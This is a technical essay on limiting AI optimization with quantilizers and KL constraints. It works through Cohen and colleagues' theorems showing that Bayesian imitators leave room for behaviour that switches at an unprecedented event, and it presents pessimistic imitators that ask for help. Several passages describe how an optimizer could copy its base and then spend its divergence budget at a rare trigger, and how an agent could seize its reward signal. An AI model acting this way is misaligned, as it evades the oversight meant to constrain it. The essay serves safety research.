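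Reading samples is more informative than watching the loss. If designers read 3,000 of the base's outputs and find none from another author, they can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.001. They can read far fewer if they sample the quantilizer's output instead, because selection concentrates high-scoring foreign material there. If that material makes up 10% of the output, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including some. But readers must recognize what they are looking for, and a plan from Jermyn's well-meaning biologist would look fine. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out this way. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the base's outputs are catastrophic, designers would have to read about 300,000 and find no catastrophic ones.

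### Why two small divergences do not add up to safety

Many systems limit optimization with KL regularization instead of a quantile. They penalize or cap KL(optimized‖base), the divergence of the optimized policy from the base. Training has already made KL(trusted‖base) small, so both policies are close to the base. This doesn't guarantee that they are close to each other, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

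Proposition 1 of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, makes the failure precise. However small a limit designers set on KL(optimized‖base) and KL(trusted‖base), both can meet it while KL(optimized‖trusted) is infinite. The proof uses a coin. Suppose the limit is 0.001 nats. The trusted policy always produces tails, while the base and the optimized policy both produce heads with a probability of 0.0005, half the limit. The three divergences are:

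- KL(optimized‖base) = 0, because the two are identical.
- KL(trusted‖base) = −ln(0.9995), or about 0.0005 nats.
- KL(optimized‖trusted) = ∞, because the optimized policy sometimes produces heads and the trusted policy never does.

The same construction works for any other limit. The coin is also an example of the mixture above, with ε = 0.0005 and other authors who always choose heads.

The divergence in this example is infinite even though heads comes up only once in 2,000 tosses. The proposition shows that two small divergences can't rule out a forbidden action, but whether the action becomes common depends on the optimizer's KL budget. Making an event with base probability p certain takes ln(1/p) nats, so an optimizer can switch entirely to the other authors, whose share is 0.001, with 6.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,026, so a budget of 10 nats is enough to always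 do something that the base does once in 22,000 episodes. Better training would shrink the other authors' share but not remove it, because an imitator with limited evidence can't exclude everything its demonstrator would never do.

If designers knew that the base never makes any action more than M times as likely as the trusted policy does, they could still bound the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. A quantilizer multiplies base probabilities by at most 1/q, so its expected hidden cost would be at most M/q times that of the trusted policy. With M = 2 and q = 0.01, the factor would be 200, compared with 100 if the base matched the trusted policy exactly. Ordinary training provides no such M. In the coin example, no finite M exists, because the base gives the action a probability of 0.0005 and the trusted policy gives it zero.

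### How the share changes over a long text

So far ε has been fixed, but in a long text it changes with every passage. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.001 that a text is fiction, and the next three passages are each 20 times as likely in fiction as in a careful person's records. Each passage multiplies the odds of fiction by 20, so the probability rises to about 2% after the first, 29% after the second and 89% after the third. A 0.01-quantilizer is in danger after the first passage, well before the model is mostly writing fiction, because ε is already larger than q and high-scoring fiction could fill the entire output.

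Plain sampling from an ideal predictor keeps the average probability of fiction at 0.001, with the probability rising in a few texts and falling slightly in the rest. If the careful human is writing, the odds of fiction have at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of ever rising 8,000-fold, as they did here.

This protection can fail when some of the text comes from outside the predictor, such as the alarms, messages and measurements that an AI system reads while operating a plant. In a real emergency, each of these might further raise the predictor's probability that the text is fiction.

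Quantilizing one passage at a time can also cause drift. Suppose dramatic passages score highest, and the careful human writes one 5% of the time while the novelist always does. A dramatic passage is therefore 20 times as likely under fiction. A system that applies a 0.05-quantilizer to each passage separately will choose a dramatic one every time, because dramatic passages score highest and always make up at least 5% of the base. After three steps, the base is 89% fiction. Each choice on its own was not unusual for the careful human, but that human would write three dramatic passages in a row only once in 8,000 texts.

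If the system instead writes all three passages as one plan and quantilizes the plans at q = 0.05, plans with three dramatic passages make up only about 2.2% of the output, even if they score highest. Under the base, about 0.11% of plans are of this kind, and most of those come from the novelist.

Context can also lower the probability that the model is writing fiction. Three passages that are each 20 times as likely to come from the careful human as from a novelist would reduce that probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8 million. Routine forms and logs may therefore make a base safer, as long as later text doesn't undo their effect. Checking samples from short prompts provides little evidence of how the model will behave after many pages.

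### Quantilizing each step or the whole plan

The compounding that Taylor found in repeated games occurs even when the base is exactly the trusted policy. Each step can contribute a factor of up to 1/q, so for a plan of T steps

Q(plan) ≤ B(plan) × (1/q)^T.

Quantilizing complete plans keeps the factor at 1/q. Suppose an operator sets ten valves, the base opens or closes each with equal probability, and exactly one of the 1,024 combinations bursts a pipe. If the proxy favours the dangerous setting at every valve, a system that keeps the higher-scoring half of the options at each valve will certainly burst the pipe, while one that keeps the higher-scoring half of the complete combinations will do so with probability at most 1/512.

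Designers could compensate by raising q at each step, but little optimization would remain. To keep the total factor at 100 over ten steps, they would need q = 0.63 at each step, which discards only the worst 37% of the base distribution. Over 1,000 tokens, they would need q = 0.995, which discards only about 0.5% at each token.

Stepwise quantilization is easier to justify when the steps don't affect one another and the total harm is the sum of separate harms. Each harm, and therefore the total, then grows by a factor of at most 1/q. Sorting unrelated letters might come close to meeting these conditions, but writing a long document doesn't, because each passage changes the probabilities of later passages and of each possible author.

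The same accounting applies to KL regularization. Even a small average divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough for a behaviour with a 1-in-22,000 chance under the base distribution to become certain. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over an episode rather than the divergence per token.

To quantilize whole plans, the system has to generate many complete plans to find one in the top 1%, and score them before it knows how the world will respond. A plan for a conversation or a repair therefore has to cover each case that might arise, or the system has to rely on simulated responses. A compromise is to plan in blocks and quantilize each block as a single action. With q = 0.1, two blocks of 50 steps have a worst-case factor of 100, compared with 10 for a single plan of 100 steps and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 steps quantilized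 separately.

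## Proof that Bayesian imitators leave room for unprecedented actions

Training an imitator only on the recorded actions of one careful human would remove the novelists and reckless experts from the base distribution, but the base would still give some probability to actions that this human would never take. The record doesn't show what the human would do in kinds of situations it doesn't include, so an imitator that weighs the possibilities fairly has to give some probability to several of them.

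### Two hypotheses that no data can separate

Suppose a pump operator has always responded to an alarm by calling the supervisor (action A) and has never responded by switching the alarm off (action B). Let E be the event that two alarms sound at once, which has not happened yet. A Bayesian imitator considers two hypotheses about the operator:

- The constant hypothesis: the operator always does A.
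- The switching hypothesis: the operator does A until E happens, and B from then on.

The switching hypothesis has a longer description because it must also specify E and B. Suppose it takes 10 more bits, and the imitator halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit. The switching hypothesis then starts with 1/1,024 of the constant hypothesis's weight. Both predict A with certainty at every alarm before E, so the demonstrations don't change the ratio of their weights. When two alarms first sound at once, the imitator gives B a probability of 1/1,025, regardless of how many demonstrations it has seen.

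More data does greatly reduce the weight of many other hypotheses. If the operator switched the alarm off at random once in 1,000 alarms, the chance of 10,000 calls to the supervisor in a row would be only about 1 in 22,000, so after such a run the random hypothesis has very little weight. The run doesn't count against the switching hypothesis, which makes no distinctive prediction until E.

One demonstration after E would show whether the demonstrator switches to B, and designers who thought of double alarms could stage one. But there can be about a thousand events with 10-bit descriptions and about a million with 20-bit descriptions. A new moment may also be the first instance of several events, such as the first double alarm and the first alarm on a public holiday. Each hypothesis that switches to B at one of these events adds to B's probability.

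The imitator is right to leave room for unprecedented actions, because people do change their behaviour when something new happens. An operator who has called the supervisor for 20 years would leave the building if it caught fire, but an imitator that ruled out any change would predict another phone call.

### The ideal imitator

Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for an imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer can express. In their setting, a history x is a sequence of alternating actions and observations, and trusted humans took the first k actions. Each hypothesis h is a program that reads a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. The imitator averages over the hypotheses:

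B(a | x) = Σ w(h | x) × h(a | x).

This has the same form as the mixture over possible authors, and Bayes' rule again sets the weights w(h | x), but every hypothesis is about the same careful demonstrators. The prior weight of a hypothesis is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits.

Bayesian prediction with this prior over all programs is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s. No computer can carry it out exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will run forever without producing an output. Theorists use it as an ideal of prediction with unlimited computing power.

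In this setting, an event is a set of histories. It happens when the history so far belongs to the set, and it is unprecedented if no earlier stage of the history belonged to it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the set of histories in which the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The designers score whole histories with a proxy utility U that runs from 0 to 1. A policy's value is the average score it would get if the world responded as the mixture predicts. Write K for description length, and suppose that E happens for the first time at the end of history x. For any target v below the best achievable value, Theorem 1 guarantees that some policy π has a value above v and stays close to the imitator for the rest of the episode:

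KL(π‖B) < Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × B(x)) + d.

Here B(x) is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The constant d is the length of the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The formula does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved.

The proof builds π into the mixture itself:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy worth more than v and then follows it. The program needs U. It also needs the number v × B(x), because it cannot compute a policy's value exactly. It can only compute rising lower estimates of the value multiplied by B(x), and it stops once an estimate passes that number.
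2. For each hypothesis h, make a copy that behaves like h until E happens and follows π afterwards.
3. Count the extra code. The copy needs a test for E, the utility function, the number from step 1 and some connecting code, which together take at most Δ bits. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of h.
4. Compare the weights at the moment E happens. The copy and h have made identical predictions until then, so the data have changed both weights by the same factor. The copy still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of h.
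5. Add up over all hypotheses. Their weights sum to 1, so the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and every copy now follows π.

After E, the imitator therefore gives every plan at least a fixed fraction of the probability that π gives it:

B(plan) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × π(plan).

The ratio π(plan)/B(plan) never exceeds 2^Δ, so its average logarithm, which is the KL divergence, cannot exceed Δ bits. The pump example uses the same argument, with a single original hypothesis and Δ = 10.

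The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2, which can mislead a reader about the units. The proof gives a bound of Δ bits, or Δ × ln 2 nats, which is about 69 nats when Δ is 100. If the logarithm in the printed formula is natural, the formula gives about 144 nats for the same Δ, which is still a true upper bound but about twice as large as the one proved. If the logarithm is base 2, log 2 is 1 and the formula gives exactly the proved bound in bits.

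An optimizer can use its KL budget unevenly, because the total divergence over an episode is the divergence up to some moment plus the expected divergence after it. It can copy the base without using any of the budget, wait for an unprecedented event that is simple to describe, and use the whole budget then. Waiting works only if the goal isn't urgent. Proposition 1 in the same paper already showed that two small divergences can't rule out a forbidden action, and Theorem 1 adds how many bits of divergence it takes to make such behaviour certain.

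One term in that total depends on the history. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as independent of the number of demonstrations, but B(x) becomes extremely small as the history grows, and writing it out exactly could take many bits. They respond that v can vary freely, so one can choose a v that makes v × B(x) a simple number, though that v will be somewhat further from the optimum.

A rough calculation suggests that this term is moderate. Suppose B(x) is about 2^(−1,000,000). Writing down an exponent of that size takes about 20 bits, and 7 more bits bring the number within 1% of the largest allowed value. The term then adds roughly 27 bits, plus some overhead for marking where each number ends. For a less probable history, with B(x) about 2^(−10,000,000), it adds about 3 more bits. The bound therefore depends only weakly on the amount of data.

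### Why more demonstrations barely help

Training on more data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, because more simple events have already happened. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest new event in that person's second month of life. Their Proposition 2 shows that this improvement is very slow. As t grows, the description length of the simplest unprecedented event that will happen at any time after step t rises more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

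The proof uses the arrival of time step T as an event that has never happened before. Describing this event takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10^(10^10), have very short descriptions, and however long the record is, some of these numbers lie beyond its end. A 1970 theorem by Zvonkin and Levin gives the rate at which the shortest such description grows as the record lengthens.

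Powers of ten show how slow this is. Naming the step 10^n takes roughly log₂ n bits beyond a fixed overhead. Squaring the number of demonstrations, say from a million to a trillion, doubles n, which adds about one bit and so only halves the guaranteed share of the copies.

However, Proposition 2 allows the event to happen at any future time, and in practice no agent will reach step 10^(10^10). If an agent starts after a million demonstrations and runs for a thousand steps, only events within those thousand steps matter. Naming an arbitrary step in that range takes about 20 bits, compared with about 27 bits if the agent starts after a hundred million demonstrations. For events that have no simpler description, a hundred times as much data therefore cuts the share by a factor of about a hundred. The difficult events are those like a new year or a first double alarm, whose descriptions don't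 get longer as the record grows.

Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since developers still encounter road conditions missing from their enormous datasets. This is good evidence that new situations keep arising, but not evidence of how much probability a trained network gives to strange actions in those situations.

### Why maximizing a score takes few bits to describe

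A short program can produce very intricate behaviour. A program that plays perfect chess needs only the rules and an instruction to examine every line of play to the end. It would take impossibly long to run, but the description-length prior depends only on the program's length. A program that maximizes reward can also be short. If the utility function adds up the rewards an agent receives, K(U) is small, and the search is part of the constant d. The search gets the knowledge of the world it needs from the mixture, which the copy can compute with a fixed amount of code.

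To conclude that behaviour with a short description is harmful, Cohen and colleagues add an explicit premise that a near-maximal score is unacceptably risky. They have in mind an agent that could take control of its own reward signal and set it to the maximum permanently, in a setting where only unsafe strategies of this kind can keep reward near the maximum. If a careful plan could score just as well, Theorem 1 would still hold but would give designers no cause for alarm. They also acknowledge that their experiment with the base model Mixtral did not confirm that high-scoring policies are simple because they are optimal.

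### A worse way to measure distance

Cohen and colleagues considered replacing the limit on KL divergence with one on total variation distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move to turn one policy into another. Their Theorem 2 shows that this limit is worse, even when the base is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Under it, the best-scoring policy raises the probability of an action only if that action is optimal for the proxy.

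The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the best policy within the limit gave some suboptimal action a higher probability than the base does. Moving a little of that probability to a plan made up entirely of optimal actions would raise the policy's score. The policy would also stay within the limit, because the removal brings it closer to the base by at least as much as the addition moves it away. This contradicts the assumption that the policy was the best.

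For example, if the limit is 0.05 and the top-scoring plan causes a catastrophe that the careful human would never cause, the optimizer can follow that plan almost 5% of the time and act like the human otherwise. A KL constraint to the same trusted policy would rule out the catastrophe, because the divergence is infinite if the optimizer gives any probability to an action that the trusted policy gives zero. A quantilizer would never choose it either. Both protections require the base distribution to give the catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, and an open-minded imitator will not do that.

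### What follows for a quantilizer

Theorem 1 concerns KL constraints. The following step is an inference from its proof, not a result that Cohen and colleagues state.

The proof bounds π(plan)/B(plan) for every plan, and a quantilizer is defined by the same kind of bound. If a system quantilizes whole plans with q = 2^(−Δ), π satisfies the quantilizer's bound. Quantilizing gives the highest expected proxy utility of any policy within that bound, so the quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as π's, which is above v. Suppose the best possible score is 1 and v is 0.99. Then at least 90% of the quantilizer's output scores 0.9 or more. If only unsafe plans score that high, most of the output is unsafe, even though every demonstration came from a careful human.

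Taylor's guarantee still holds in this case, but it gives no protection, because the base's catastrophe rate would be at least about 2^(−Δ), and 1/q times that is 1.

At larger quantiles, the copies can supply at most 2^(−Δ)/q of the output if their share of the base is exactly 2^(−Δ):

| Extra bits Δ | Share of the base | Largest share of output at q = 0.01 | Largest share of output at q = 0.001 |
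|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 10% | about 98% |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

The result therefore depends on the size of Δ. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise a plan's probability by at most 6.6 bits. If a planner takes 500 characters of code that compress to 2 bits each, Δ is above 1,000, and the copies' guaranteed share is far too small for any practical quantile to raise to a significant probability. An optimizer allowed to diverge from its base by 0.01 nats per token can diverge by about 1,440 bits over 100,000 tokens. On these figures, the full theorem is a much more serious problem for long-running agents under a loose KL constraint than for a system that quantilizes whole plans at a moderate q.

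Other kinds of harm need far fewer bits. The copying argument works for any policy that a program can follow, and a fixed habit such as switching off every alarm needs no search, utility function or history-dependent number. Switching to the habit takes little more than the bits that describe the event and the habit. If the proxy happens to reward quiet control rooms, a quantilizer will select for the habit. To keep the risk from one such habit below one in a million at q = 0.01, designers need its share of the base to be below one in a hundred million. Any habit that takes fewer than about 27 bits to switch to would exceed that share.

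Quantilizing each step separately makes the total allowance larger. Ten steps at q = 0.01 allow up to 66 bits in total, though no more than 6.6 at any one step. A switch that begins with one very unusual action would remain unlikely, but one that begins with several slightly unusual actions could happen, because each of them makes the next more probable under the imitator.

### Whether neural networks resemble the ideal imitator

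Cohen and colleagues name the gap between Solomonoff induction and real machine learning as the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that Solomonoff induction merely formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning about probabilities. If something goes wrong with Solomonoff induction, developers should worry more about the same problem as their systems become more careful and open-minded.

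This reply is persuasive about the basic point in the pump example, since no reasoner can learn from alarm records what an operator would do in a situation the records don't contain. It is less persuasive about quantities, because the share 2^(−Δ) comes from a specific prior over programs, and a real network might weigh possibilities differently.

Researchers disagree about how closely language models resemble Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) take opposite sides in their titles. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the comparison. Solomonoff induction averages over programs, while a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns a finite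 family of vector transformations, and there is no general mathematical equivalence between the two.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make the fullest recent case for the resemblance in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They argue that any successful general learner needs a built-in preference among hypotheses, that a preference for short programs is the only known candidate that works universally, and that frontier AI systems seem to roughly approximate it. As part of their evidence, they cite a proof by other researchers that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible settings produce functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They leave open whether this bias extends to all short programs. Hutter also co-wrote the paper containing Theorem 1, so their support is not independent of it.

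Ebtekar and colleagues also address the worry that Δ might be too large to matter, by proposing to measure description length relative to the information a learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but its title is enough to specify it for somebody who has memorized the play. Likewise, a planner might take 1,000 bits to write from scratch but very few for a system that already contains one.

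For a language model trained on a lot of text about planning, the relevant description might be a phrase like "from then on, maximize the reward". If each of its six words had a 1 in 10 chance of following the words before it, the phrase would take about 20 bits to encode. Estimates of Δ can therefore range from about two dozen bits to more than a thousand, depending on what knowledge is taken as given.

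Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that the comparison with neural networks explains much. Description length depends on the universal machine, meaning the programming language used to write the descriptions. For two machines fixed in advance, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but if the machines are chosen after the sequence, the lengths can differ by any amount. The switch at E in Theorem 1 could therefore take 10,000 bits to describe in a language chosen by a critic and a single bit in one chosen by a defender. Ebtekar and colleagues would choose the machine based on the information actually available, which is reasonable but hard to turn into a number for a given network.

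Sterkenburg also notes that for any practical prediction method, one could pick a universal machine and finite limits under which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. So calling language models approximations of it doesn't show that they have the property in Theorem 1.

No real imitator can include every computable hypothesis with useful weight. Sterkenburg presents a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

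Theorem 1 doesn't need such a large class, though. Its copying step works for any set of hypotheses that also contains a switching version of each member with not much less weight. The argument wouldn't apply to a model that assumed fixed habits, but such a model would also fail to predict that the operator leaves during a fire. The stories a network learns from include many characters who behave one way until something unexpected happens and then behave quite differently.

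### Close on average, unpredictable after a rare event

Training pushes a model toward some Bayesian mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) starts from the ideal case, a mixture over the tasks in the training data, weighted by how often each task occurs. This is the Solomonoff mixture only if the tasks follow a description-length prior, and there is no particular reason to expect that of human text.

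Real training is imperfect, so Li and Teng asked how much of the ideal mixture's behaviour remains in a model that comes close to it. They measured closeness by η, the KL divergence of the ideal mixture from the model. The extra prediction error, averaged over tasks in their training proportions, is at most about 0.7η. For a single task with prior weight w, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w, and Li and Teng proved that no better general bound is possible.

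Their construction resembles an unprecedented event. If the mixture gives an opening sequence a probability of one in a million, the model's next N predictions after that opening can be replaced with coin flips. Each replacement counts for at most one bit towards the limit η, and only when the opening occurs. Even if η is 0.01 bits, the model's predictions can be random for 10,000 steps after the opening without exceeding the limit.

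After a rare event, a network that matches the ideal almost perfectly on average might still give a strange action much less or much more probability than 2^(−Δ). Theorem 1 therefore doesn't provide a lower bound on the danger from a real network, and a low average loss doesn't provide an upper bound.

Li and Teng's results do support giving important but rare families of tasks a larger share of the training data. If such a family makes up a fraction λ of the data, its error term becomes η/λ, however rare it was before. Raising the share of emergencies from one in a million to one in a hundred would make this term 10,000 times smaller, provided the model is equally close to its new ideal. Designers have to know which situations to include, as with the staged double alarm.

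### What networks do with unfamiliar inputs

Experiments and theory on extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the range of the training data, give some idea of what a network might do after such an event. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) contains a numerical counterpart of the pump example, in which the two candidates are the sine function and a ninth-degree polynomial approximation of it. Between −π and π they differ by at most about 0.007, but at 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 800. If random noise in the data hides the small difference, no test inside the training range can show which function produced the data.

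How a network resolves this kind of ambiguity depends on its design. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a theory of very wide networks and some toy problems to show that the predictions of standard networks become extremely large outside the training range. A single normalization layer, which rescales the signals inside a network, prevents this. Transformers normally contain many such layers.

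Language models also end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and so keeps every output between 0 and 1. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the outputs of such networks tend to approach a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the single prediction that would have done best on average over the training data.

An imitator that fell back in this way would respond to a double alarm with the operator's usual mixture of actions. If the operator never switched off the alarm in training, the imitator could give that action a probability well below the Bayesian 1 in 1,025, which would help a quantilizer. But in a fire, the same imitator would call the supervisor. *Exactness at Inference* describes this kind of failure as in some ways more dangerous than an exploding prediction, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible output.

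These findings come mostly from numerical inputs and may not carry over to text. A report of two simultaneous alarms consists of familiar words in a fairly ordinary order, so a language model may not process it as unfamiliar. It might combine what it has learned about alarms, operators and emergencies, and its answer could be sensible or could follow the pattern of a story. Either way, the network returns a complete set of probabilities, and we can't tell from them whether a prediction rests on thousands of demonstrations or is a guess about a situation that none of them covered.

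## Proofs for imitators that abstain when uncertain

An imitator can show that it is uncertain by leaving some probability unassigned. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. In the later paper that contains Theorem 1, Cohen and colleagues call this a pessimistic imitator and recommend it over a Bayesian one as a base distribution.

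### Taking the minimum

The imitator ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight, the weight each has given the data so far. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The threshold α is between 0 and 1, and the imitator keeps more hypotheses when α is smaller.

Suppose there are two possible actions, A and B, three hypotheses, and α = 0.05:

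| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of A | Probability of B | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Often B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes (0.09/0.99 is about 0.09) |
| Always B | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | No (0.01/1.00 is 0.01) |
| Bayesian average | | 0.945 | 0.055 | |
| Pessimistic value | | 0.60 | 0.01 | |

If B has the higher proxy utility, a 0.05-quantilizer that samples from the Bayesian average always returns B, because B's 5.5% probability covers the entire top 5%. If the quantilizer uses the pessimistic values as its base, it can return B at most 0.01/0.05 = 20% of the time. The pessimistic values sum to 0.61, so an imitator that acts on them directly asks for help 39% of the time.

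The quantilizer can need less help than the imitator. Its cap on A is 0.60/0.05 = 12, well above 1, so it can return A the other 80% of the time without asking for help. It has to abstain only when the pessimistic values sum to less than q.

Designers must not rescale the pessimistic values to add up to 1. In this example, rescaling would raise B only from 1% to 1.6%. But if α were 0.01, the imitator would also keep the hypothesis "always B", and A's minimum would fall to zero. B's 1% would then be the only probability assigned, and rescaling would raise it to 100%. Best-of-n sampling can have the same problem. If draws of "ask for help" count toward the n, no action is more than n times as likely as its pessimistic value. Redrawing until there are n real actions amounts to rescaling.

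The pump operator's first double alarm shows how this works for unprecedented events. A Bayesian imitator would switch the alarm off once in 1,025 times. A pessimistic imitator with α = 0.0001 keeps both the constant and the switching hypothesis. These contradict each other, so both minimums are zero and the imitator asks the operator. The answer eliminates one of the hypotheses, so the imitator can handle the next double alarm alone. With α = 0.01, it would drop the switching hypothesis and call the supervisor without asking.

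### Why no action exceeds the demonstrator's probability

If the true hypothesis about the demonstrator is among those kept, the minimum can't be higher than the true probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the true hypothesis stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

The reason is the same one that gives a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and never borrows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 coins. When the data come from the demonstrator, the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight, like the gambler's holdings, doesn't rise on average. The true hypothesis can leave the set only if its weight falls below α, which requires its inverse weight to grow by a factor of w/α. The chance that this ever happens is at most α/w, which is 1 in 1,000 when w = 0.01 and α = 0.00001.

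The α in the worked example keeps the arithmetic simple but is far too large for safety. If the true hypothesis had started with a weight w of 0.09, the upper limit on the chance of losing it would be 0.05/0.09, or 56%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below w. Designers therefore have to estimate w without knowing which hypothesis is true, and the paper gives no general method for doing so.

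Cohen and colleagues concluded that any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic base is also within that budget of the demonstrator. This holds because lowering the base's probabilities can only raise the log-ratios that make up the divergence. Suppose the demonstrator in the example is "usually A", and an optimized policy chooses B 20% of the time. The policy's divergence from the demonstrator is 0.43 nats. Measuring against the Bayesian average understates this as 0.12 nats, while measuring against the pessimistic base overstates it as 0.83 nats.

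This also removes the problem that two small divergences don't guarantee safety. In the earlier coin example, the trusted policy gives heads a probability of exactly zero. A pessimistic base that keeps the true hypothesis does the same, so any policy that ever produces heads has an infinite divergence from that base.

The quantilizer's guarantee follows just as quickly, although Cohen and colleagues state only the KL version. Write P(a) for the pessimistic value of an action and H(a) for the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Then

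Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q ≤ H(a)/q,

and the rest of the original proof gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_H[c]/q.

This is Taylor's bound with the careful human in place of the learned base. If the quantilizer sometimes asks the human to act, the harm from the human's actions adds at most 1 to the factor, making it at most 101 at q = 0.01.

The bound fails if the true hypothesis is no longer in the set, so designers have to add the risk of losing it. Suppose the demonstrator causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 plans, q is 0.01, and the chance of losing the true hypothesis is 1 in 1,000. The total risk for one plan is then about 0.2%, half of it from each source. Lowering α a hundredfold would make the risk from losing the true hypothesis negligible, but the imitator would ask for help more often.

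The inequality still holds for plans of many steps, where the pessimistic value of a plan is the product of the values at each step. However, complete plans can have very little total probability. If the imitator would ask for help 1% of the time at each of 1,000 steps, complete plans have only about 0.004% of the probability, and a 0.01-quantilizer would have to stop for help in more than 99% of its runs. For every run to produce a complete plan, the imitator would have to ask for help at no more than about 0.46% of steps.

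### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked for help would satisfy these safety results and be useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda therefore also proved a limit on asking. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the sum of θ³ over an infinite run has an expected value of at most

|A| × (24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions.

The cube comes from how the imitator learns. When a predictor sees the right answer after every prediction, the squares of the remaining disagreements between hypotheses have a finite expected sum, because each disagreement soon produces evidence against at least one of the hypotheses. The pessimistic imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks, which it does with probability θ, and this adds a third factor of θ.

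A finite sum of cubes means that θ can't stay above any fixed positive level forever, but requests may never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

The formula gives enormous limits, even for a toy problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on one in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions about each meal. There are about half a million possible agents, and a client quits if convinced that the recommendations follow the wrong pattern. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. The theorem's limit for the same problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if every possible agent starts with equal weight. The toy result is encouraging, but the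 hypotheses were few and simple, and the true one was certain to be among them.

Asking the human also affects safety when the imitator acts without a quantilizer. The human might choose the same action the imitator would have chosen, so an action's total probability can reach (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. In the worked example, if "usually A" is true, B's total probability is 1% plus 39% of 1%, or 1.39%. This is much lower than the Bayesian 5.5%, but the (1 + θ) factors multiply over a run. At θ = 0.01, their product over 1,000 steps is about 21,000.

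Cohen, Hutter and Nanda turned this into a bound on the probability of any bad event, based on the event's probability if the demonstrator always acted. As that probability falls, the bound shrinks too slowly to be numerically useful in practice. With two actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability is under about e to the power of minus 170 million. The bound is this weak because the theorem limits requests only on average, and a rare disaster might occur in just those runs with unusually many requests. Designers could do better by tracking the product during the run and handing all remaining decisions to the human before it exceeds, say, 10. No bad event would then be more than 10 times as likely as under the human alone, as long as the true hypothesis stays in the set.

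### Hypotheses that wait for their moment

Michael Cohen announced the imitator in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how the number of requests depends on the true hypothesis's prior weight. Christiano imagined N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, unknown in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis fails to predict the right action. The imitator can't tell these decisions apart, so it has to ask every time. If the hypotheses have equal prior weight, the number of requests is 1 divided by the true hypothesis's weight. For a realistic model of a person, that number would be astronomically large.

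Cohen agreed, and added that the proved bound is worse than that. The reply was that most learning is unlike the example. Early on, large groups of hypotheses make the same mistake and one observation eliminates them all, so the number of requests grows only with the logarithm of the inverse weight. The hypotheses that lead to many requests are those that predict the human perfectly until one chosen moment, as the switching hypotheses in Theorem 1 do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest starting with a long record of demonstrations to raise the true hypothesis's weight, but this does not separate it from hypotheses that agree with the whole record.

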